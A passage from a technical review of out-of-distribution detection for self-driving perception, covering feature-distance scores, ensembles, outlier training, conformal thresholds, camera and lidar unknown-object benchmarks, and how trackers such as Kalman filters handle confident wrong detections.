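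Several variants address such problems. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. According to *MahaVar* (2026), this is meant to improve the detection of OOD inputs close to the training data. Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ first scales every feature vector to length 1. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) uses it as a reference method. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that Mahalanobis++ beat the original Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on a convolutional network and 61% on vision transformers. *MM++* (2026) combines features from several layers before measuring the distance.

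In 2022, Sun and colleagues proposed a nearest-neighbour score that needs no Gaussian assumption. It measures the distance to the k-th closest training example instead of the closest, so that a single odd training image can't make everything near it look familiar. With k = 1, the score resembles the algorithm of Garov and Chaudhuri, which accepts any input within a fixed distance of a training example.

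The main drawback is storage. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features per image and ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so storing the features at four bytes per number takes about 10.5 gigabytes. Keeping only a sample of them saves space, but rare familiar inputs may then look isolated. *CORE* describes the typical failure as hubness. With many features, a few training points become the nearest neighbours of disproportionately many inputs, and OOD inputs can appear close to familiar ones.

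Neither distance helps when the features of unfamiliar inputs overlap with those of familiar ones. Both can also work on the combined features of a fusion network, but good results on one sensor don't guarantee that they will.

### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points. In 2017, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed using ensembles to estimate uncertainty. The networks should agree where the training data constrained them and disagree elsewhere.

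Suppose two networks classify an object as either a pedestrian or a cyclist. If both output (0.5, 0.5), both predictions mark the object as ambiguous. If one outputs (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the average is still (0.5, 0.5), but the predictions conflict. Entropy, which measures how evenly confidence is spread across the classes, is 0.69 for the average prediction in both cases. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions leaves 0 for the ambiguous object and 0.37 for the disputed one, so only the second looks unfamiliar.

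An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computation of one. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble by running a single network repeatedly with random units switched off each time. Only one network has to be trained and stored, but each input still needs many passes.

Hein and colleagues cite earlier work on medical images to dismiss both ensembles and dropout as OOD detectors, which seems too strong as a general verdict. Under their theorem, different networks can become certain of different classes far from the training data, and an ensemble would register that disagreement. The more serious weakness is that networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake. If every network in an ensemble confidently classifies a deer as a cyclist, there is no disagreement to measure.

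### Training with outliers

Developers can also show the network examples of what it should doubt. They add a second term to the training loss, which penalises confident predictions on a set of outliers:

total loss = classification loss on training images + λ × confidence penalty on outliers

The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, the outliers are real images from another dataset. Hein and colleagues instead used synthetic noise, which made up half of the images in each training step. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing random values, then blurring the result.

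For the CIFAR-10 network, this lowered the average confidence on noise from 0.83 to 0.10, the minimum possible with ten classes. But an optimiser allowed to change each pixel by up to 30% of its range could still raise the confidence to 0.99. In a second version, Hein and colleagues searched for such changes during training and penalised those too, which reduced this confidence to 0.11.

The second version did not reduce accuracy on familiar images. It lowered FPR95 from 78.3% to 11.8% on photographs of house numbers, but only from 71.5% to 71.1% on CIFAR-100, whose pictures resemble those of CIFAR-10. A car's network is more likely to face a case like CIFAR-100, because an unfamiliar object would be photographed by the same camera and on the same kind of road as familiar ones.

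Other methods create outliers closer to the familiar classes. Virtual outlier synthesis (Du and colleagues, 2022) fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and samples points from its low-density edges. Li, Kang and colleagues note that synthetic outliers can be irrelevant to the inputs that occur in practice, while real ones may be rare or expensive to collect. Training on outliers can also reduce accuracy on known classes whose appearance has changed, as described earlier.

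### An early automotive test

Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, combined outlier training with a feature distance. They cropped labelled objects from two driving image datasets, KITTI (four classes) and nuScenes (ten classes). A second network generated images near the boundaries between classes, and the classifier learned to give every class equal confidence on those images.

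The mean logits of each class were computed after training. A new object's familiarity score was the cosine similarity between its logits and the mean logits of its predicted class, which depends on the angle between the two vectors and not on their lengths. The OOD inputs were ImageNet test images, which were not used in training.

Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) with familiar objects as the positive class. It is high if the detector can accept most familiar objects while accepting few OOD ones. They also computed it with OOD images as the positive class.

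| Training | Score | KITTI, familiar positive | nuScenes, familiar positive | KITTI, OOD positive | nuScenes, OOD positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Softmax | 62.1% | 64.5% | 86.4% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary | Dropout, 100 passes | 54.7% | 55.1% | 82.5% | 78.9% |
| Ordinary | Cosine similarity | 81.3% | 88.8% | 80.1% | 82.8% |
| With outliers | Softmax | 79.0% | 75.0% | 94.7% | 90.6% |
| With outliers | Cosine similarity | 89.9% | 91.5% | 90.3% | 87.9% |

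Most of the improvement on the main measure came from changing the score, which adds almost no computation. On nuScenes, cosine similarity alone raised AUPR from 64.5% to 88.8%, and the generated outliers added less than three points. Dropout did worse than plain softmax despite needing 100 forward passes. With OOD images as the positive class, however, softmax after outlier training scored highest on both datasets.

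Nitsch and colleagues also report detection accuracy, the share of images sorted correctly at the best possible threshold. On KITTI, three combinations of training and score all reach 84.61%. A detector that gave every image the same label would probably reach that figure too, which would make the best method's 89.61% an improvement of only five percentage points.

One of their examples resembles a problem a car faces on the road. A Viennese horse-drawn carriage, absent from nuScenes, passed as a car under the softmax score even after outlier training, while cosine similarity flagged it. But the test as a whole was easier than real driving. ImageNet photographs differ from crops of driving video in framing and subject, so a score could separate many of them by style. Some of the ImageNet images also showed cars, which counted as OOD. And because the researchers cut out the familiar objects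 using human labels, the test provides no evidence about objects that a detector would have missed.

### How the scores rank now

Two recent comparisons of scores for already trained classifiers found no overall winner. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 scores on their 56 networks with eight sets of OOD images. SCALE, which adjusts the features before computing an energy score, had the best average rank, 5.15. GRAM, a 2020 method that uses feature statistics from many layers, came second at 6.54, and maximum softmax probability was among the lower-ranked scores.

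Much of SCALE's success came on networks trained in the standard way, and it did considerably worse on some of the others. The combination of network and score accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either alone, and the type of OOD image accounted for 34%. For networks trained with more elaborate methods, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest-neighbour distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM.

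A more accurate classifier is not necessarily better at OOD detection either. Average AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. Some techniques that raise accuracy further, such as training on blends of two images, compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so familiar and OOD inputs overlap more.

Krumpl and colleagues tuned the adjustable settings on a validation set that included OOD images. This probably makes some methods look better than they would in practice, because an engineer preparing for unknown objects may not have such images.

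Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on smaller image sets and found that the best family of scores changed with both the network and the OOD data. On convolutional networks, energy and the largest logit did best when the OOD images resembled the training classes. Scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images grew less similar. On vision transformers, the leading scores mostly measured the part of the features that can't be reconstructed from a compressed description of the training data. Simple scores based on confidence were best at finding ordinary misclassifications on both types of network.

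They also tried to predict which scores would work well on a new network from the arrangement of its features, without any OOD data. This worked between two convolutional networks, but on ImageNet models and fine-tuned vision transformers the predicted shortlist did about as well as a random one of the same size. So an engineer still has to test several scores on the network that will go into the vehicle. Neither comparison included ensembles, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier warn that their results may not apply to object detection.

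### Setting the threshold

Engineers usually set a threshold using only familiar data. They compute the score for familiar inputs held out from training and put the threshold where 95% of them pass, as for FPR95. The inputs must be held out because training examples look too familiar. For example, under nearest-neighbour distance with k = 1, every stored training example scores zero because its nearest neighbour is itself.

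Conformal prediction is a similar procedure that comes with a guarantee. *Beyond Confidence* (Kumar, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) uses it with two thresholds, one for choosing a set of plausible classes and one for abstaining.

The first threshold, q, is set from n labelled calibration examples. Each example is scored as −log p, where p is the confidence in the correct class. If α is the permitted error rate, q is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α) in ascending order. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th-lowest score. For a new input, the prediction set contains every class whose −log confidence is at most q. If q is 1.6, the set contains every class with a confidence of at least 0.20, so confidences of 0.70 for pedestrian, 0.25 for cyclist and 0.05 for car give the set {pedestrian, cyclist}. The set is guaranteed to contain the correct class with a probability of at least 1 − α, here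 90%.

If the new example comes from the same source as the 99 calibration examples, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. It is therefore among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time, however good or bad the network is. This assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration examples and the new example does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption. An OOD input breaks it by definition, and no set of known classes can contain the correct answer for a kangaroo.

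On CIFAR-100 images, coverage (the share of sets that contained the correct class) fell from 92.3% to 77.2% as simulated motion blur increased. On ImageNet images in simulated fog, coverage stayed at 90% or above, but the theorem no longer applied, so this result was specific to that network and that fog.

Driving data cause two further problems even without unfamiliar inputs. Successive frames show the same objects, so 1,000 frames from one drive provide much less information than 1,000 independent examples. The guarantee is also an average over all conditions, so a system with 95% coverage by day and 70% at night would meet a 90% target if four-fifths of its inputs came from daytime.

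Kumar and colleagues use a second threshold to decide when the system should abstain. They choose the value that maximises the difference between the rates of correct and unnecessary abstentions on the calibration data. This threshold has no coverage guarantee. For the predicted class, −log p is the maximum softmax probability on another scale, so the threshold has the same weaknesses as that score.

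The system abstained more often as conditions worsened, rising from 27% to 58% on CIFAR-100 under motion blur. On ImageNet, however, it abstained on roughly half of all images even under mild disturbances and on up to 63.4% in rain, and a car could not treat that many objects as unclassifiable.

The ranking argument also works for any OOD score computed on familiar inputs. If the engineer sets the threshold by the same formula, the detector will flag at most a share α of exchangeable familiar inputs on average. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee how many OOD inputs the detector will catch.

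### False alarms per second

Scoring each object separately produces more false flags than scoring whole frames. If a sensor's detector reports 30 familiar objects per frame at 10 frames a second, the OOD detector examines 300 objects a second, and a threshold that passes 95% of them falsely flags 15 a second. Stricter limits on false flags require much more calibration data. The last column gives the minimum number of independent familiar objects the conformal formula needs to produce a threshold.

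| False flags | Share of familiar objects that must pass | Minimum calibration objects |
|---|---|---|
| 15 per second | 95% | 19 |
| 1 per second | 99.67% | 299 |
| 1 per minute | 99.9944% | 17,999 |
| 1 per hour | 99.99991% | 1,079,999 |

A stricter threshold also misses more OOD objects, and neither AUROC nor FPR95 measures how many. In the earlier example, familiar values are normally distributed around 0 and OOD values around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 0.92. The threshold that passes 95% of familiar inputs catches 64% of OOD inputs, but the threshold that allows one false flag a minute catches about 3%.

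Genuine OOD objects are also rare. If one is in view for two seconds per hour of driving and the detector flags it in 80% of frames, the detector produces 16 correct flags an hour. At the 95% threshold, it also produces 54,000 false ones, so about one flag in 3,400 is correct. Requiring three flags in a row would remove nearly all the false ones if errors in successive frames were independent, but they are usually correlated. For example, a familiar car with an unusual trailer looks just as unusual a tenth of a second later.

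## Unfamiliar objects in camera, lidar and radar detection

An image classifier produces an output for every image, so an OOD method always has something to score. An object detector also determines how many objects to report, so it can fail on an unfamiliar object in two ways. It may report a kangaroo as a cyclist, or it may miss the kangaroo entirely. Most OOD methods for detectors score each reported box, so they can flag the false cyclist but not the missed kangaroo.

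### Unknown objects that get no box

Training a detector to ignore the background also rewards it for ignoring kinds of objects that are not labelled. A confidence threshold then removes any remaining weak detections.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) measured how often detectors fail to report unknown objects on the usual camera benchmark, which Du and colleagues introduced together with virtual outlier synthesis. Researchers train a detector either on PASCAL VOC, which contains everyday photographs with 20 labelled classes, or on BDD100K, which contains driving images. They then run it on images from COCO and OpenImages selected to contain none of the training classes. A Faster R-CNN trained on the driving images reported no objects in 59% of the OpenImages pictures and 45% of the COCO ones.

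AUROC and FPR95 leave out unknown objects that the detector doesn't box, because both are calculated from the scores of boxes. Suppose a scene collection contains 100 unknown objects, the detector puts a box on 40 of them, and the OOD score has an FPR95 of 16%. The score flags about 34 of the 40 and lets about 6 pass as known classes. The other 60 have no box to score. Even a perfect OOD score would therefore find only 40 of the 100 objects, and AUROC and FPR95 would look just as good if the detector had boxed only 10.

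Montoya and colleagues propose metrics that use the labels of the unknown objects. Unknown recall is the share of these objects that the system detects as unknown, and the normalised open-set error is the share that it reports as a known class. *Identifying Out-of-Distribution Samples in Real-Time for Safety-Critical 2D Object Detection* (2022) uses camera images of airborne objects and similarly counts unknown objects predicted as background separately from those predicted as a known class. However, its OOD objects were artificial, consisting of 332 renderings of three 3D models.

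The two errors affect different objects. Montoya and colleagues grouped unknown objects by their similarity to the training classes, so a fox counted as near for a detector trained on dogs. Detectors were more likely to misclassify near objects as known classes and more likely to miss dissimilar objects. A better OOD score would therefore help mainly with near objects, while dissimilar objects require a detector that can find them.

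### SAFE

*SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) adds an out-of-distribution (OOD) score to each object that a trained camera detector has boxed, without retraining the detector.

1. **Choose the layers.** SAFE reads features from convolutional layers that combine a residual connection with batch normalisation. ResNet-50, a common first stage for detectors, has four of them. A residual connection carries a layer's input past some of the processing, which helps differences between images to survive in the features. Batch normalisation rescales features using means and variances recorded during training. These statistics don't fit an unfamiliar input, so the rescaled values can become abnormally large.
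2. **Extract each object.** For each box that the detector reports, SAFE crops the corresponding region from the four layers, reduces each crop to a list of numbers and joins the lists.
3. **Create substitute outliers.** SAFE changes each training image x to x + ε × sign(g), where g shows how the detector's error would change with each pixel. Every pixel shifts by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the error. The image still shows the same objects in the same places.
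4. **Train a small classifier.** A three-layer network learns to distinguish the features of objects in the original images from those in the altered ones. Its output, between 0 and 1, is the OOD score.

The classifier never trains on unfamiliar objects, so the method relies on the assumption that a kangaroo, for example, disturbs the four layers in much the same way as altered pixels do.

The table gives FPR95 for a Faster R-CNN based on ResNet-50. The last column, from Montoya and colleagues, gives the share of test images in which an ordinary Faster R-CNN detected no objects.

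| Training data | OOD images | Softmax | Virtual outlier synthesis | SAFE | Images with no box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | OpenImages | 73.1% | 51.3% | 20.1% | 27% |
| PASCAL VOC | COCO | 71.0% | 47.5% | 47.4% | 36% |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 79.0% | 35.5% | 16.0% | 59% |
| BDD100K | COCO | 80.9% | 44.3% | 32.6% | 45% |

SAFE did much better than softmax throughout, but its lead over virtual outlier synthesis depended on the test images. With PASCAL VOC and COCO, the two methods had almost the same FPR95, and SAFE's AUROC was lower (0.803 compared with 0.887). SAFE's best FPR95, 16.0%, came from the dataset combination in which the detector most often reported no objects.

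The choice of layers explains part of the result. With PASCAL VOC and OpenImages, random sets of 16 other layers gave an average FPR95 of 66.1%, compared with 26.7% for all 60 layers and 20.1% for the chosen four. With COCO, the difference between all layers and the chosen four was only about one percentage point.

SAFE can fail when an unknown object resembles a known one. In an example from Wilson and colleagues, the detector labelled parts of an aeroplane as a car and a truck, and SAFE accepted both labels. This fits the finding that near objects are the ones detectors most often confuse with known classes.

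### Known objects in the unknown test set

The camera benchmark also mislabels some correct detections. It treats every detection in a COCO or OpenImages picture as wrong, on the assumption that these pictures contain no known classes. Montoya and colleagues found people and parts of people in them, some unlabelled. They also found dining tables, a PASCAL VOC class, in pictures where only the cutlery, glasses and food were labelled. If a detector correctly finds a person in one of these pictures and the OOD score does not flag the detection, the benchmark counts this as a failure.

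This contamination probably makes good methods look worse than they are. But as in the test by Nitsch and colleagues, a score may separate driving images from ordinary photographs partly by style, which would make a method look better than it is. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and this may differ between methods, so the ranking in the table above is less certain than it appears from the differences.

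Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images, first automatically by label and then by inspecting the rest. Their corrected benchmark has six test sets of 908 to 1,873 images. Benchmarks for image classification have similar errors. *ICONIC-444* (2026) cites aeroplanes in supposedly unfamiliar pictures of the sky, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) notes that a recheck of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images found no valid class for 2,597 of them.

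### Rejecting the whole image

In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) argue that OOD detection has no clear definition for single detections, because nobody labels every pixel of the training images. An object that a detector reports as a pedestrian, such as the traffic cone discussed earlier, may be new or may have appeared unlabelled in thousands of training images. They also consider the usual test sets of 1,000 to 2,000 images too small.

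They propose judging the whole image instead. In their test, the detector has to reject 110,000 OOD images, which contain no known objects, and accept 45,000 images that do contain known objects. They score each image by averaging 1 minus the confidence over its three most confident detections. For a Faster R-CNN trained on road scenes, this score had an AUROC of 0.973. Summing over all detections instead gave 0.271, far worse than chance, probably because a detector can output up to 100 boxes for an image that contains only a few objects.

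The high AUROC depends on the choice of OOD images. For a Faster R-CNN trained on everyday photographs, AUROC was 0.998 on images of house numbers but 0.837 on Objects365, whose images most resembled the training data.

A whole-image score can also miss a single unfamiliar object. If a frame shows three cars, each detected with a confidence of 0.95, its score is 0.05 whether or not a kangaroo stands between them. An empty motorway may get a high score because it contains nothing to detect. The method is better suited to recognising that a camera has left its usual surroundings or no longer produces a usable image. Oksuz and colleagues allow for this use by not penalising a detector in their test for rejecting the most heavily corrupted images, which may not show enough to detect objects reliably.

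The criticism of box-level tests is right about the definition of "unknown", but a car still has to deal with individual objects. A more practical solution is to define "unknown" by a list of classes, remove every training image that contains objects from those classes, and count how many of those objects the detector misses. Lidar researchers have done the first two steps.

### Objects inserted into lidar scans

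Unknown objects are difficult to collect for a lidar test because lidar datasets label only a few classes, and scans from different sensors differ in laser beam pattern and recorded echo strength. Huang and colleagues therefore inserted objects into scans from KITTI. Their detector, PointPillars, divides a scan into vertical columns and was trained to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

The inserted objects came from four sources: the CARLA driving simulator; objects that KITTI's evaluation ignores; background objects that the detector had mistaken for pedestrians, such as potted plants and bike racks; and unusual vehicles from the Waymo dataset, such as diggers and scooters. The researchers placed each object at its original distance, so that its point density stayed realistic, but in a random direction. They kept an inserted object only if the detector reported it with a confidence above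 0.3, so the test excludes every unknown object that the detector missed.

They computed several OOD scores for each detection, most of them described earlier. One not described earlier used a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible mapping from the features of familiar objects to a simple distribution. This mapping makes it possible to compute the density of familiar features at any point. The table shows AUROC for each source of objects.

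| Score | All | Simulated | Ignored by KITTI | Mistaken for pedestrians | Waymo vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.828 | 0.832 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.835 | 0.853 | 0.787 | 0.869 | 0.806 |
| Disagreement between dropout passes | 0.605 | 0.450 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.838 | 0.883 | 0.863 | 0.725 | 0.883 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.903 | 0.936 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.854 |

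Softmax and the normalizing flow performed almost equally overall, but the flow was much better on background objects mistaken for pedestrians, and softmax was much better on the objects that KITTI ignores. Mahalanobis distance was mediocre overall but was the best score for Waymo's unusual vehicles. A different mixture of objects could therefore change which method ranks first, and overall AUROC is a poor guide to how well a method detects a particular kind of obstacle.

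Huang and colleagues suggest combining several methods. This would catch more kinds of unfamiliar object, but each method adds its own false alarms. If two methods each flag 5% of familiar objects, and their errors are independent, flagging an object when either method does raises the false alarm rate to 9.75%.

### Rare classes as unknown objects

In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2024) argue against inserting objects into scenes. An inserted object doesn't leave the empty shadow that a real one does by blocking the laser, and its echoes may be stronger or weaker than those around it. A detector could react to these signs of editing instead of to the object. Huang and colleagues had anticipated the point about shadows and argued that their detector had already seen inserted objects in training, where they are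 commonly used to add variety. That makes the missing shadow less useful for spotting the inserted object, but the scene is still unrealistic.

Kösel and colleagues instead used real objects from the nuScenes dataset, which labels some rare classes that its standard test ignores, including animals, debris, pushchairs and police vehicles. They treated these classes as unknown and removed the training scenes that contained them, about 35% of the training data, so that the detector could not learn to treat them as background. The detector's accuracy on known classes (mean average precision) fell only from 55.6% to 54.1%.

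Their OOD method resembles SAFE but creates its substitute outliers by distorting known objects. It randomly selects half of the labelled objects with at least five lidar points and scales each one separately in length, width and height, so a truck may end up long, flat and narrow. The scaling factor is between 0.1 and 0.5 with a probability of 80%, and between 1.5 and 3 otherwise. A small classifier then learns to distinguish distorted objects from ordinary ones, using the detector's features at the centre of the box, the box itself, the logits and the predicted class. This lets it detect contradictions, such as a box four metres wide classified as a pedestrian. The method adds about 2 milliseconds per scan.

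The detector missed most of the distorted objects, so during training the researchers took features from the labelled boxes instead of the detected ones. In the test, they scored only detections whose centre lay within half a metre of a labelled object's centre, so the results don't account for objects the detector missed.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC | AUPR with OOD objects positive |
|---|---|---|---|
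| Softmax | 44.6% | 0.889 | 13.7% |
| Energy | 73.8% | 0.822 | 5.3% |
| Normalizing flow | 85.9% | 0.670 | 3.0% |
| Kösel and colleagues' method | 37.0% | 0.890 | 24.7% |

The new method's AUROC was nearly the same as softmax's, but it found unknown objects with fewer false flags, which matters more when unknown objects are rare. Still, the validation set contains 204,528 known objects and only 4,513 unknown ones. If the detector found every object, the FPR95 threshold would flag about 10,200 known objects and 2,800 unknown ones, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

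The normalizing flow, joint best in Huang and colleagues' test, was the worst method here. The two tests used different detectors, sensors and objects, and the results don't show which difference caused the change in ranking. Softmax did well in both. SAFE's preferred type of layer didn't transfer to lidar either. In Kösel and colleagues' test, layers of that type had an FPR95 of 56.4%, compared with 37.0% for the later layer they chose.

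*Detecting What Matters* (Taha, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) points out that using rare classes as the unknown objects limits them to classes already in the dataset and reduces the variety of familiar ones. Here, almost three-quarters of the unknown objects belong to one class, things that people push or pull, such as shopping trolleys. Only 37 are animals, so the test provides almost no evidence of how well a detector handles unfamiliar animals.

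### Scoring every lidar point

The network in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) assigns a class and an OOD score to every lidar point, so it doesn't need a bounding box. A clustering algorithm then groups the flagged points into objects. The system may therefore find objects that a detector would ignore, although the network can still label them as background. In one example, a standard network labelled the points of an armchair on the road as part of the road.

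Class imbalance is a serious problem when scoring individual lidar points. In SemanticKITTI, a labelled lidar dataset, vegetation accounts for more than a quarter of all points, while people, bicycles and traffic signs often account for less than 1% each. A network tends to favour common classes and assign lower confidence to rare ones. A fixed score such as energy applies the same rule to every class, so it can flag an ordinary cyclist as unfamiliar.

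The method corrects for this with a learned weight. For K known classes, the network produces K ordinary logits and K additional ones that represent unfamiliar inputs. Let A be the sum of the exponentials of the ordinary logits and B the same sum for the additional ones. The OOD score is

score = log((A + B) / A) × W.

The logarithm is 0.01 when A is 100 and B is 1, and 4.6 when A is 1 and B is 100. The weight W depends on the pattern of a point's logits, which the network compares with a learned table of typical predictions that holds 16 numbers for each class. W is never less than 1, so it can raise the score of a point with an unusual pattern but cannot lower any other point's score.

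Training also requires examples of unfamiliar objects. To create them, the researchers select a patch of road with a radius of 0.75 to 1.5 metres, raise some of its points by up to 0.4 metres in a smooth random pattern, and label the resulting irregular lump as OOD. They also use points that belong to none of the known classes, such as points on rubbish bins and parking meters. Because these come from a limited range of objects, the network only has to give them an OOD probability of at least 0.9, rather than 1.

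They tested the method on Spotting the Unexpected (STU), a set of road recordings from a 128-beam lidar. Its unknown objects include real hazards and objects researchers placed on the road, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. Point-level average precision is the share of flagged points that really are OOD, averaged over thresholds that catch more and more of the OOD points. The method reached 61.31% on the test set. The next best in the comparison, a deep ensemble, reached 5.17%, hence the claim of a more than tenfold improvement. The comparison omits the same group's earlier method from 2025, although the paper describes that method as an advance on this benchmark.

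The object-level results are much weaker. An unknown object counts as recovered if a predicted cluster overlaps it with an intersection over union above 0.5. The last column below is calculated from the published recall and recognition quality, which also counts false objects.

| Method | Point-level average precision | Unknown objects recovered | False objects per recovered object |
|---|---|---|---|
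| Largest logit | 0.95% | 26.14% | 89 |
| Network trained on unlabelled classes | 3.92% | 17.64% | 18 |
| Deep ensemble | 5.17% | 16.75% | 12 |
| Neural Distribution Prior | 61.31% | 25.58% | 1.5 |

The new method recovers only about a quarter of the unknown objects, slightly fewer than using the largest logit. But it reduces the number of false objects for each one recovered from 89 to 1.5, which is a large practical gain because a car could not react to 89 false obstacles for every real one.

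Some of the objects counted as missed may have been partly flagged. The researchers acknowledge that the edges of their predicted objects are imprecise, and a cluster that covers 40% of a chair counts as a miss even though it might still make a car slow down. Large and nearby objects dominate the point-level figure because they return more points, while the object-level figure gives a bucket the same weight as a sofa.

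Object recovery was 50.5% on the validation set but only about half that on the test set. Average precision fell less, from 74.2% to 61.3%. For road hazards, the drop in recovery is more worrying because it suggests that performance depends heavily on which objects and roads a test includes.

The paper reports a test-set value of 3.3% for the reversed form of FPR95, which measures the share of familiar points wrongly flagged as unfamiliar. At that rate, a scan with 100,000 familiar points would produce 3,300 false flags for the clustering step to handle.

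The artificial lumps contribute more than the learned weight that gives the method its name. On the validation set, removing the weight reduced average precision from 74.2% to 58.7%. Using only the lumps as outliers gave 67.1%, and using only the unlabelled classes gave 2.1%. Treating both as equally reliable gave 11.0%, so adding poor outliers to good ones greatly lowered precision.

Li, Xiang and colleagues report that the method barely affects the recognition of known classes. The average panoptic quality, which combines finding objects with outlining them correctly, was 52.4% on STU, compared with 52.7% for the original network. However, some individual classes changed much more. Quality fell from 71.5% to 40.4% for the road surface and rose from 30.8% to 65.1% for open terrain. The road was almost unaffected on SemanticKITTI, so these changes may be specific to the small STU set used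 for known classes. The drop in road quality still deserves checking before anyone uses the method in a car that also relies on the network to find the road.

### Detection without object classes, and radar

A perception system can also deal with unknown objects by judging whether they are dangerous, without identifying them. Taha and colleagues train a network that combines camera and lidar data to label objects as harmful or harmless, depending on whether they lie in a danger zone ahead of the car. The zone turns with the steering angle, and its length in metres is a minimum safe distance plus twice the car's speed in metres per second.

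A kangaroo in this zone has a correct label even if no kangaroo appeared in training. Without object classes, the network can't mislabel the kangaroo as a cyclist, but it may still fail to detect it, because it learned what objects look like from a limited set of examples. The researchers report that the network handled unseen classes well, but they trained and tested it in simulation.

Traditional radar processing clusters reflections without using object classes, so it detects an unknown object that reflects radio waves well just as it would a familiar one. It misses an object when the echo is too weak to stand out from the background. Radar is therefore a useful complement to camera and lidar networks, which may output no box for an unfamiliar obstacle on the road.

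Like the road classifiers described earlier, a radar or sonar classifier with a fixed list of ships or aircraft cannot correctly identify an unlisted type. The camera and lidar experiments don't provide error rates for this task. A target's echo can change greatly with viewing angle, so a familiar ship at an unusual angle might look less familiar than a new type at a common one. Tests could withhold whole classes from training, as Kösel and colleagues did, report results separately for each withheld type, and count the targets that produced no detection.

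## What a tracker does with a confident wrong detection

When a detector reports a kangaroo as a cyclist and nothing flags the error, the tracker receives a box, a class and a confidence, just as it would for a real cyclist. The confidence can affect whether the tracker keeps the detection, which track the detection joins, how far it moves that track, and how strongly it counts as evidence that the object exists.

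### Four uses of confidence

Most trackers first discard detections with low class confidence, as Lee and Waslander (2024) note in *UncertaintyTrack*. A confident wrong detection passes this filter, which may also discard a correct detection of an unfamiliar object if the detector gave it low confidence.

ByteTrack, a widely used tracker, assigns high-confidence detections to tracks first and low-confidence ones in a second round. It can therefore match a false detection with a confidence of 0.9 to a pedestrian's track before it tries a correct detection with a confidence of only 0.4.

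Some trackers also use confidence to set the measurement variance R. Meng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep LG-Track*, multiply a preset R by a factor α that depends on the detection's confidence s:

α = 0.6 / s if s is above 0.6, and α = exp(1 − s) otherwise.

A confidence of 0.95 reduces R by 37%, and a confidence of 0.3 doubles it, so a confident wrong detection pulls the track slightly harder than an average detection does. If a track has gone unmatched for a long time, a low confidence raises R by less, because the track's prediction has become unreliable too.

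Finally, a tracker can use a detection's confidence when it calculates the probability that an object exists. In the rule by Küppers described earlier, each detection multiplies the odds that the object exists.

### Class confidence and position uncertainty

Class confidence does not measure how accurately the box is placed. Meng and colleagues show examples from video of dense crowds in which the class confidence was high but the detector's separate confidence in the box's location was only 0.06 or 0.04. Some partly hidden pedestrians had low class confidence but high location confidence.

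A detector can be overconfident about whether its detections are correct and underconfident about where the boxes are. Küppers found this on driving images with a version of Faster R-CNN that predicts a variance for each box coordinate. Recalibrating the position uncertainty did not fix the existence probabilities, whose calibration error stayed between 0.17 and 0.19.

Position errors also tend to have heavier tails than a Kalman filter assumes. On everyday photographs, the errors of Küppers's detector followed a Cauchy distribution more closely than a normal one. If half of all errors are below 2 pixels, about 6% exceed 20 pixels under a Cauchy distribution, compared with practically none under a normal one. A variance that fits typical errors is therefore far too small for the largest ones.

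### A wrong position

Suppose a tracker's prediction of a pedestrian's distance is correct but uncertain (P = 1 m²), perhaps because the track is new. The next measurement is wrong by 2.5 metres. For example, condensation on the camera lens might have hidden the pedestrian's feet, so the detector put the bottom of the box too high. The measurement after that is correct and has an R of 0.04 m² (a typical error of 0.2 metres). The predicted variance grows by 0.1 m² between frames.

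The table compares two values of R for the wrong measurement. The first is the tracker's normal value, and the second is the value it uses when the measurement has been flagged as poor.

| Quantity | R = 0.04 m² | R = 4 m² |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation variance S | 1.04 m² | 5 m² |
| Squared innovation / S (gate: 6.63) | 6.01 | 1.25 |
| Gain | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Distance the track moves | 2.40 m | 0.50 m |
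| Variance after the update | 0.04 m² | 0.80 m² |
| Variance at the next frame | 0.14 m² | 0.90 m² |
| Squared innovation / S for the next, correct measurement | 32.4 | 0.27 |

The wrong measurement passes the gate in both cases. With the normal R, it moves the track almost the full 2.5 metres and makes the filter's position variance very small. The next measurement, which is correct, is 2.4 metres from the prediction, so the gate rejects it.

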